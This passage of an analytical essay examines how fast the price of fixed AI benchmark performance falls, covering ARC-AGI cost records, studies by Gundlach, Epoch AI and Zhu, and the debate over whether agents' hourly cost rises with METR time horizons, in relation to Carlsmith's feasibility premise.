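Several systems reached high scores at high prices here too, and others undercut them quickly:

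| Costly result | Later, cheaper result | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview: 45.1%, $77.16 (November 2025) | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 52.9%, $1.90 (December 2025) | 41-fold |
| Poetiq's system built on Gemini 3 Pro: 54%, $30.57 (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6: 68.8%, $3.64 (February 2026) | 8-fold |
| Land's system: 72.9%, $38.99 (early 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1%, $0.96 (early 2026) | 41-fold |

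*Gemini Takes the Lead* is the source for Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. These price falls took weeks or a few months, compared with a year or more for ARC-AGI-1. The starting prices were also much closer to human pay, so they had less far to fall. Some of Land's original cost was wasted on failed calls.

By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking cost about $3.60 per solved puzzle, far below the panel's $17, but it left nearly half the puzzles unsolved. Two months later, Opus 4.6 beat the average individual's score at about $5.30 per solved puzzle.

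The best available score often costs much more than a slightly lower one. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 Thinking, from the same launch, scored 52.9% at $1.90. Pro cost about eight times as much per puzzle for an extra 1.3 points. Headlines usually give the frontier cost, which is the cost of the best performance available at that date.

Vahdati and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 cost $1.88 per puzzle on the first set and $3.64 on the second, while the full version of Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $7.17 and $13.62. For both models, the harder second set cost about twice as much. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that frontier models have narrowed the gap between the two sets only by spending orders of magnitude more.

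Prices haven't fallen with every release. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the model matched earlier leaders on both sets in July "at slightly higher cost". By then the costs were small. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes the cost of that model's scores, above 90% on both sets, as negligible.

### Did the same ability become cheap?

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so that model did not become affordable. The o3 it released in April 2025 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model had a different architecture, was smaller, handled images as well as text and used less compute. Judging by the published scores, buyers who wanted the 87.5% that o3-preview achieved in December 2024 had to wait until November 2025 for a commercial model at that level.

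o3-preview had also trained on the benchmark. OpenAI said that it used 75% of the public training puzzles, about 300 of the 400. Training puzzles exist for that purpose, and the private puzzles on which ARC Prize scored the model were different ones, but this still means that a general model had been prepared for a particular kind of test. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this preparation. The released o3, which OpenAI says it didn't train directly on ARC data, did worse, but it was also smaller and used less compute, so we can't tell how much the training contributed.

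The later, cheaper models may have had even more preparation. Developers can generate hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles in the same style, and the winners of the 2025 ARC competition needed that many to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues suspect that much of the progress on the leaderboard comes from such data, but they can't check because the companies don't disclose what they train on. Developers can also tailor the harness to the benchmark. Poetiq, a company that builds harnesses around other firms' models, reported 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2 and said that the model had received no special training. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, one observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer.

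Tuning on ARC-AGI-1 probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because a model that had only learned those puzzles shouldn't do well on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with high compute. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% for under a dollar per task, so it has at least some ability that o3-preview probably lacked at any price.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games, which makes it a harder test of whether the ability transfers. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in September, scored 94.5%, 72.9% and 3.26%. Models could now solve puzzles cheaply at above o3-preview's level, but they had gained little skill at exploring a new environment, which is closer to the planning that Carlsmith's premise requires. The 8,800-fold fall in price is therefore for a fixed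 score on one benchmark, which is an imperfect proxy for a fixed capability.

When ARC Prize announced the o3-preview result, it noted that a large ensemble of specialised, low-compute programs from its competition could already score 81% on the competition's own hidden puzzles. That was a different test set, but it suggests that a score around 75% was expensive only when it came from a general-purpose language model. Much of the change in 2025 came from general models catching up on cost with programs written for the puzzles. For Carlsmith's purposes the general models are the relevant ones, since a program that only transforms grids could never be an APS system.

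### Costly results without a cheap successor

All the examples so far come from two sets of grid puzzles, and the same few companies produced most of the cheaper results. The examples are therefore closer to one success than to several independent ones.

ARC-AGI-3 is the main unresolved case. Before any model did well on it, a run could cost a great deal and achieve almost nothing. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the 55 semi-private games at a cost of more than $10,000, which is over $180 per game. When GPT-6 Astra mastered the games in September 2026, it cost $342 per game, about 27 times what ARC Prize paid people per attempt before bonuses. Five more models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored above 96% by mid-November, but ARC Prize lists their scores without costs, so there is no published evidence yet that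 anyone can match Astra for much less.

There is some reason to expect costs to fall more slowly this time. Astra's expense comes from playing through long games, with a call to the model at each turn, so developers can't remove it by cutting 1,024 samples to one. Savings have to come from fewer moves, less text per move or cheaper tokens. In ARC Prize's tests with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra already used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, which leaves limited room to cut moves further. But switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter roughly halved Astra's token use, so the way a harness handles the record of the game can still matter a lot.

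Developers missed a cost target in the ARC competition. ARC Prize promised in 2024 to keep its Grand Prize open until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%. Entrants run their systems on Kaggle, with a compute budget of $50 and no internet access. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams entered in 2025, when the contest had moved to ARC-AGI-2, and that the top score was 24%. The winning system cost $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial models soon passed 75% on these puzzles, but they cost about five times as much and ran on hardware that no entrant could have used. A price that an ordinary customer can afford can still be too high for someone who wants to run many copies on a tight budget.

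Failures of this kind are also harder to find than successes. When a costly result becomes cheap, developers advertise the new price and compare it with the old one. Usually nobody repeats a result that stays expensive, so there is no second price to compare. ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on leaderboard entries makes these failures even harder to find. The published record probably makes rapid price falls look more common than they are, though nobody has counted the costly results that other developers tried and failed to make cheaper.

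## How fast does the price of a fixed level of performance fall?

Other researchers have tracked prices across many more models and subjects than the ARC-AGI results cover. Their estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to 1,000-fold, partly because the researchers measure different things.

The price per token can move differently from the fixed-capability price and the frontier cost, because those two also depend on how many tokens a task takes.

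Suppose the best model in some year scores 50% on a test, using a million tokens per task at $10 per million. The frontier cost and the fixed-capability price of a 50% score are then both $10 per task. A year later, tokens cost $5 per million. A new model scores 50% with only 400,000 tokens per task, which cost $2, while the new best model scores 70% by reasoning through 20 million tokens, which cost $100. The price per token has halved and the fixed-capability price has fallen fivefold, but the frontier cost has risen tenfold.

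### Whole benchmark runs

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both the fixed-capability price and the frontier cost. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of the firm Artificial Analysis, always using the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, so a model that reasons at length counts as expensive even if its tokens are cheap.

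They did this for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; a set of competition mathematics problems modelled on an American contest called AIME; and SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems. For each one they fitted the equation

ln(price of the run) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × *t*,

where *t* is the date in years and logit(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The term with the score holds performance constant, so the price of an unchanging score falls by a factor of e^(−*β*₂) each year. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a cost-conscious buyer would ignore it.

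| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME-style problems | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year, but the interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half. SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three benchmarks on which models work as agents, taking many steps with tools, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of work that matters most to Carlsmith's premise.

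The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for scores in the highest band but only 1.7-fold a year for scores in the lowest.

To find out how much of the fall came from better algorithms, the team looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its cheapest price should be close to the cost of serving it. The price of a fixed score from these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves a little over 3, which they credit to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and smaller models. (The 1.43 assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. The title of the source they cite has performance per dollar *improving* by 30%,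 which is a factor of 1.3 and would raise the algorithmic part to about 3.5.)

That threefold gain applies only to the most cost-efficient open-weight models. When the team included all open-weight models, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain. They suspect many developers were optimising for something other than cost on this benchmark, such as speed or other skills.

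Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This range is based on little data because few models ever set a record. The team's frontier samples contain seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. Some of the improvement in scores came from the higher spending. Among the cost-efficient models on GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the team held the cost of the run constant.

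### From token prices to task prices

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had reported much faster price falls. It tracked the price of the cheapest tokens from any model that reached a given benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues put the price falls in this series at 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the score.

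Epoch AI's data includes the price of matching GPT-4 Turbo's 87% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2023, a million tokens from GPT-4 Turbo cost $15. GPT-4o brought the price down to $7.50 in May 2024, Llama 3.1 to $3.50 in July, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to $0.18 in February 2025. The price fell 83-fold in fifteen months, with a 19-fold drop between the last two models. According to Stanford's AI Index, as repeated in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of GPT-3.5-level tokens similarly fell from $20 to $0.07 per million in about two years.

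These figures don't include how many tokens a model needs, which mattered less before reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says in a footnote that the earlier series "isn't ideal evidence" because it doesn't account for reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to developers training for the tests.

The same essay, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that inference costs will be a lasting burden, compares two models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. Tracking only the price per token would therefore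 have shown an increase. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of the essay's "very roughly" estimated trend of 5- to 10-fold a year.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a fuller study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which accounts for the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. According to a Portuguese news article, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they identified the cheapest model that reached each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023 onwards, or 13-fold a year. It fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) and 39% to 43% in games (7- to 9-fold).

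The study's most striking example is a much faster price fall than its average. A GPQA Diamond score equivalent to 81.25% correct cost $0.30 per question with an OpenAI model from January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall, or at least 80-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the study's measurements begin in 2023, so the earlier part of its price chart is extrapolated.

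The fall also slows with time. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price of a new level of performance falls about 66% per quarter when a model first reaches it, and 32% per quarter two years later. This is equivalent to slowing from a 75-fold fall per year to one of under 5-fold. A yearly rate measured just after a record therefore shouldn't be extrapolated very far. However, the pattern is an average over the five benchmarks and is pronounced in only three of them.

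### A much slower estimate

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a far slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and estimated how the price of a token changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other defensible ways of handling errors in the capability scale give declines of 1.4- to 2.4-fold a year.

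Nearly all of this decline came from new models that were more capable but launched at roughly the old prices. The prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. The index therefore fell in jumps, with half of the decline coming in February and September 2025. It didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

Known differences between the studies explain only part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. Zhu's main index covers the whole market, whereas Gundlach et al. and Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to reach a given score. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest tokens from models above each of two capability levels, and those prices fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Price per token also leaves out savings from using fewer tokens, which made up the entire saving on FrontierMath. The choice of models matters too. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, Zhu's method gives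 a 7-fold yearly fall, or 21-fold when heavily used models are given more weight.

Zhu tried to estimate the price of a completed task, which is more relevant to the feasibility clause. Zhu reported a result in August 2026 but withdrew it in the November revision, which gives three estimates that use different methods. In one, the price rises by 36% a year from April 2025; in another, it more than doubles each year from September 2025; in the third, it falls by 38% a year from March 2026. All three are compatible with no change. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they aren't enough to refute the 13-fold figure.

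The studies that count tokens are the better guide to whether a buyer could afford a particular task. They estimate a yearly price fall of roughly 5- to 13-fold on benchmark questions. Zhu's figures give reason to doubt that every kind of AI work gets cheaper at that rate, or that the rate of 2024 and 2025 continued into 2026.

### Why prices fall, and what could run out

In a forum post that preceded their paper, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues split the price of a token into two parts: how many parameters the model uses to produce it, and what it costs to serve each parameter. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. Both the computation and the memory traffic for each token grow roughly in proportion to how many of them are active.) Adding the number of tokens and the provider's markup gives the price of a task:

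tokens × active parameters × serving cost per parameter per token × markup.

Developers have reduced the number of active parameters mainly in two ways. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the answers and reasoning of a large one. In a mixture-of-experts design, each token passes through only some parts of the model. They have also trained models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software lowers the serving cost. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one by one. Newer chips lower the serving cost further, and competition reduces the markup.

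A price cut often has several of these causes. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three new models, and 20% for Terra, the middle one. According to a post on OpenAI's forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, the price of Luna's output tokens fell from $6 to $1.20 per million, while the price for Sol, the strongest model, stayed at $30. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that Luna cost $0.21 per task at its highest effort setting, about a fifth as much as Sol. At the new price, the same token use would cost about $0.04 per task.

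OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that Sol had rewritten the code that performs the model's mathematical operations on the chips, and that this and related improvements reduced serving costs by 20%. That would be enough to cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's. If there were no other savings, the ratio of Luna's price to its serving cost would have fallen to a quarter of its former level. OpenAI may have found other savings or accepted a thinner margin, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

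Savings from competition will run out first. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, they end once the price reaches the competitive level. On the AIME-style problems, prices fell 11.7-fold a year across all models and 4.7-fold among open-weight ones, so shrinking markups may account for a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a provider that charged five times its costs would have no markup left in under two years. On GPQA Diamond, the same comparison gives a factor of only 1.15, so the price decline there would slow less once markups are gone.

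Emberson and Roodman suggest that scarcity may explain part of the slowdown they found, because the first company to reach a new level of capability can charge a premium until others catch up. They didn't test this explanation.

Shortening the reasoning also has a limit, because a task that requires a hundred separate actions can't be done in fewer. Shrinking the model probably has one too. Epoch AI's essay suggests that below some unknown number of parameters, a model is too small for strong general agentic abilities, however its developers distil it.

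Hardware and software improvements have no such obvious end, but they may get harder to find. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and that each further improvement takes more effort. AI systems might supply that effort, as Sol did when it rewrote OpenAI's code. In Tadepalli's simulations, where AI progress speeds up further AI progress in this way, it keeps accelerating in 49% of runs. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold.

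### Are the cheap models as good?

All these studies treat two models with the same benchmark score as equally capable. But according to Epoch AI's essay, heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, part of the measured fall in price reflects a decline in quality that the benchmarks don't measure.

Suppose a large model costs $10 per attempt and a distilled one costs $1, and both solve 80% of a benchmark's tasks. The cost per solved benchmark task falls tenfold, from $12.50 to $1.25. If the distilled model solves only 20% of a customer's real tasks while the large one still solves 80%, the customer's cost per solved task falls only 2.5-fold, from $12.50 to $5. The distilled model doesn't lower the price of tasks it can never solve.

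Zhu's work gives some idea of how much contaminated tests could affect estimates of the price fall. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check behaved differently for models from different years, as expected if newer models had trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under one method it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. Models from different years may differ for other reasons, so this doesn't prove contamination.

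Emberson and Roodman also acknowledge the problem and add that good benchmark results aren't the same as useful work. They still consider it indisputable that the price has dropped very fast. That seems right for short questions with checkable answers. For long agentic tasks, the strongest direct evidence in these studies is the 13 data points from SWE-bench Verified.

### How long until a task is affordable?

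The yearly price fall gives a simple estimate of the wait. Let *R* be the overrun factor, the number of times the current cost of a task exceeds the cost at which it would count as affordable. If the price falls by a factor of *f* each year, the remaining overrun after *t* years is *R*/*f*^*t*. The task becomes affordable when this reaches 1, which happens at

*t* = ln(*R*)/ln(*f*).

A task that costs a thousand times too much becomes affordable in about 10 years if prices halve annually, in 4.3 years at a fivefold yearly fall and in 3 years at a tenfold one. The table adds the $5 million researcher-year from the beginning, which cost 20 times a human salary, and an overrun of a million:

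| Yearly price fall | *R* = 20 | *R* = 1,000 | *R* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43-fold (hardware alone, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate it) | 8.4 years | 19 years | 39 years |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu, per token) | 5.9 years | 14 years | 27 years |
| 2-fold | 4.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5-fold | 1.9 years | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 3 years | 6 years |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the overrun, so a task that is a million times too expensive takes twice as long to become affordable as one that is a thousand times too expensive. Errors in *f* matter most when *f* is small. With *R* = 1,000, the wait is only 1.3 years longer if prices fall fivefold a year instead of tenfold, but it grows from 10 years to 17 if they fall 1.5-fold instead of twofold. At the pessimistic end of the interval for SWE-bench Verified, prices rise and the task never becomes affordable.

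The formula also assumes a constant *f*. If the price of a new capability instead fell by 66% in the first quarter, and the quarterly rate of decline slowed steadily to 32% over two years and stayed there, prices would fall about 350-fold in those two years. An overrun of 1,000 would then take roughly 2.7 years to eliminate. Even a marked slowdown adds little to the wait if most of the fall comes early. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's overrun of 912 disappeared in fourteen months, whereas a steady tenfold yearly fall would have taken nearly three years to eliminate it.

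The price of a given level of performance can start falling only once some system reaches that level. If the cost per task at the frontier keeps rising, a capability that arrives later will also start further above an affordable price. If the cost of a first demonstration triples every year and prices then fall fivefold a year, each year's delay in the demonstration adds about eight months to the time between the demonstration and an affordable price.

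If APS systems arrive early, their price could fall slowly and still meet Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. A system first demonstrated in 2030 at a thousand times an affordable price would have to fall in price only 1.19-fold a year to become affordable by then. According to Pplware, prices have historically fallen 1.16-fold a year for lithium-ion batteries and 1.84-fold for DNA sequencing. If the first demonstration came in 2060, the price would have to halve every year, and if it came in 2065, the price would have to fall fourfold a year.

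## Do agents cost more per hour of work as their tasks get longer?

Paying an agent $1,000 for a task is expensive if a person could do it in an hour, but cheap if it would take a person a month. So a rising cost per task doesn't by itself mean that agents are becoming less affordable. The tasks may be getting longer at the same rate, and a person would also be paid ten times as much for a task that takes ten times as long.

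For a comparison with people, the useful figure is the hourly cost: an agent's cost for a task divided by the hours a skilled human would need for it. The time the agent takes doesn't enter into it. Suppose agents can do one-hour tasks for $20, a person costs $120 an hour, and the longest task that agents can do triples in length each year. A year later, the hourly cost depends on how fast the bill has grown:

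| Yearly growth in cost per task | Cost of a three-hour task | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $40 | $13 |
| 3-fold | $60 | $20 |
| 6-fold | $120 | $40 |

With sixfold cost growth, agents would become more expensive than people after about two and a half years. With twofold growth, they would get cheaper relative to people every year, even though their costs would keep rising.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's 50% time horizon, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also considers a more recent trend with a doubling time of four months, which would be eightfold growth a year. The cost of a task at the horizon could grow as fast as the horizon without agents becoming more expensive relative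 to people.

### Ord's reading of METR's cost curves

In December 2025, Ord tried to estimate hourly costs, which few people had looked at before, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He first asked METR how much it had spent testing each model. METR warned him that these totals would be misleading, because it keeps spending until performance stops improving, and sometimes far past that point. So Ord used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task.

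The chart's line for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The curve for each model rises at first and then flattens. Both axes are logarithmic. If *C* is the cost of a task, *h* its length in human hours and *k* the hourly cost, then *C* = *kh*, so

log *h* = log *C* − log *k*.

Every fixed hourly cost is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost line that still touches the curve. The point where they touch is the model's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest. At that point, 1% more spending buys 1% more horizon. (Ord says that diminishing marginal returns begin there. Strictly, they begin a little earlier, and the sweet spot is where the average return peaks, but his cost figures don't depend on this.)

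Ord also marked a "saturation point", where the slope has fallen to 0.1 and a 1% longer horizon costs 10% more. If the curve kept that slope, doubling the horizon would multiply the cost by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. He acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

His hourly figures are below, with the cost of one attempt wherever he also gives the length of the task:

| Worker | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Cost of one attempt |
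|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | cheapest | $120 | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | cheapest | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | cheapest | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | start of the plateau | $13 | |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | two-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | cheapest | $40 | |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 | $525 |

GPT-5's cost per task rises about 25-fold when task length increases less than threefold. On tasks as long as its full time horizon, o3 fails half the time and costs nearly three times as much as an engineer.

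Among the models on the chart, those with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord concludes that time horizons are growing partly because of unsustainable increases in spending, and that what agents can do in principle will diverge from what is economically feasible. Practical uses of agents would then lag further and further behind METR's trend.

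This claim bears directly on Carlsmith's feasibility clause if "financially feasible" means cheaper than people. It matters little if the clause requires only a willing buyer, because almost any company could pay $525 for an attempt at a task it cared about.

Ord also gives a reason to expect rising costs that doesn't depend on the chart. He estimates that over seven years, models' parameter counts have grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task has grown about 100,000-fold. If computation is proportional to both, it has grown 400-million-fold per task, while horizons have grown only about 4,000-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 to two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Each hour's worth of human work would then take 100,000 times as much computation as it did for GPT-2. This overstates the increase for models with a mixture-of-experts design. Still, the hourly cost has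 probably risen greatly since GPT-2, unless computation has become cheaper by a similar factor. But GPT-2's hourly cost must have been close to zero, so we can't infer from a huge rise how close agents' hourly cost is to human pay.

### How firm is the trend?

Ord acknowledges that the chart covers only a few models and that he didn't calculate a correlation or plot hourly cost against release date. In his essay he describes the evidence as "moderate", but in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a later forum discussion, he calls it "weak evidence of a noisy trend". The second description seems more accurate.

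The prices are especially uncertain. METR's page suggested that the dollar figures for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates extrapolated from the older o1. Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. If they were a fifth of the estimates, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon, well below an engineer's rate. The correction would also weaken the trend, because o3 and GPT-5 are among the models with the longest horizons. Grok 4 already fits the trend poorly, since its lowest hourly cost was the same as that of the much older Claude Sonnet 3.5.

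Some curves also turn upwards at the end, which makes it hard to say where they flatten. According to the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this happens because METR's software reminds an agent to submit an answer when it has nearly used up its tokens. Some models evidently could have submitted their solutions earlier, at lower cost.

That report includes a similar chart with tokens instead of dollars. Ord finds the same correlation there and a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, which supports his suspicion about the prices. But METR warns against comparing absolute token counts across models. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used so far, partly because OpenAI's interface made the agent use more tokens for each action. Using more than 5 million tokens brought only modest gains, so calculating the cost of reaching the model's horizon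 from the full budget could overstate that cost about sixfold.

On the token chart, METR counts any run that hasn't finished within a given budget as a failure. If the dollar chart works the same way, its horizontal axis shows a spending limit, and the average attempt costs less than that limit because some runs finish early. Ord's hourly figures would then be too high for every model, though perhaps only slightly for tasks near the horizon, which tend to take the longest.

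One comparison in Ord's figures also goes against his conclusion. GPT-5, released four months after o3, handled two-hour tasks, which were longer than o3 could manage, at about a third of o3's hourly cost. Two models from one company can't establish a trend, but they show that a newer model can handle longer tasks and cost less per hour.

### Waiting for the price to fall

Epoch AI objects that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so his data can't show how much cheaper the same work becomes later. It gives the example of an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

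Ord doesn't deny this. He writes that users would have to wait for costs to come down, and he claims that the wait will get longer. That could happen even while affordable tasks keep getting longer. Suppose that the hourly cost of newly possible tasks doubles each year and prices then fall fivefold a year, so that each year of progress adds about five months to the wait. If the longest *possible* task doubles in length every seven months, the longest *affordable* one doubles every ten. Carlsmith's premise has a deadline of 2070, so the growth in affordable tasks matters more to it than the lengthening wait.

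### Longer tasks or more spending?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees with Ord more directly in his essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He separates two reasons a model might use more computation per task. It may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or it may cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Only the second makes agents less economical, and it can't go on for long, because people will pay only so much more than the human price.

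Greenblatt expects each model's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first, as it does for people, and then increasingly steeply. He thinks a newer model mostly extends the proportional range to longer tasks and lowers the cost within that range a little.

An example with invented numbers shows how he and Ord could look at the same two models and disagree:

| | Cheap work | Work at the model's limit |
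|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1-hour tasks for $10 | 2-hour tasks for $200 |
| Newer model | 4-hour tasks for $40 | 8-hour tasks for $1,600 |

At the limit, the hourly cost has doubled from $100 to $200, the kind of increase that worries Ord. But the newer model can do four-hour tasks for $10 an hour, and the older one couldn't do them at all, so someone who never pays more than $10 an hour has still gained a great deal. Greenblatt's comparison is better for judging what agents can do affordably, while Ord's is better for judging how much of a headline time horizon an ordinary customer can use.

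Greenblatt's charts use made-up data too, and he only suspects that most progress in 2025 followed his pattern. He allows for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to the cost of human work.

Some measurements support him. A METR (2026) note on measuring agents' abilities quotes a study by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, which found that gains between generations of models come "mainly from greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". In other words, newer models can do tasks that older ones probably couldn't have done on any budget.

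Gundlach and colleagues found that costs rose at the frontier, which supports Ord's argument. Their benchmark questions stayed the same, and people would not have charged more to answer them over that time, so the whole increase is extra spending on the same tasks. However, the estimate comes from very few models, and a cost can grow very fast for a while and still be far below a human wage.

A commenter in the forum thread questions whether wages are the right comparison, since a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. That could justify a higher hourly cost where firms can't hire enough skilled people, or where speed is worth paying for. Otherwise, a firm that can pay people $1,000 to do the work has no reason to spend $3,000 on an agent, however valuable the result.

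### Whose hour?

Earlier data from METR make agents look much cheaper than Ord's figures do. Kwa and colleagues priced human work at $143.61 an hour, based on the average pay of a mid-level engineer at Google. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as paying a person to do the same task.

This result is compatible with Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful runs, which makes agents look cheaper, and they included tasks of every length, many of which were easy for the model. Ord's figure is for tasks at the edge of what o3 could do. Kwa and colleagues took their result to mean that developers could spend much more on inference and still compete with experts on cost.

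An agent's hourly cost also depends on which people are timed to set the task's length. METR mostly times skilled contractors who haven't seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues gave a few problems from their own software to such contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. One problem took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer five.

At $13 an hour, which is what GPT-5 cost on shorter tasks, an agent would do that 81-minute task for about $18. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, the maintainer's five minutes cost $10. The agent therefore costs a ninth as much as a contractor but nearly twice as much as the maintainer. Checking the agent's work costs another $7, since maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a solution. A company with experienced staff may therefore find an agent uneconomical for small jobs even if its hourly cost looks very low on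 METR's scale. The contractor's time is the fairer comparison for work that the company would otherwise give to a new hire or a freelancer.

### Evidence from 2026

For models released in 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published a chart like the one Ord used. Its tracker gives time horizons for models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but no cost per task.

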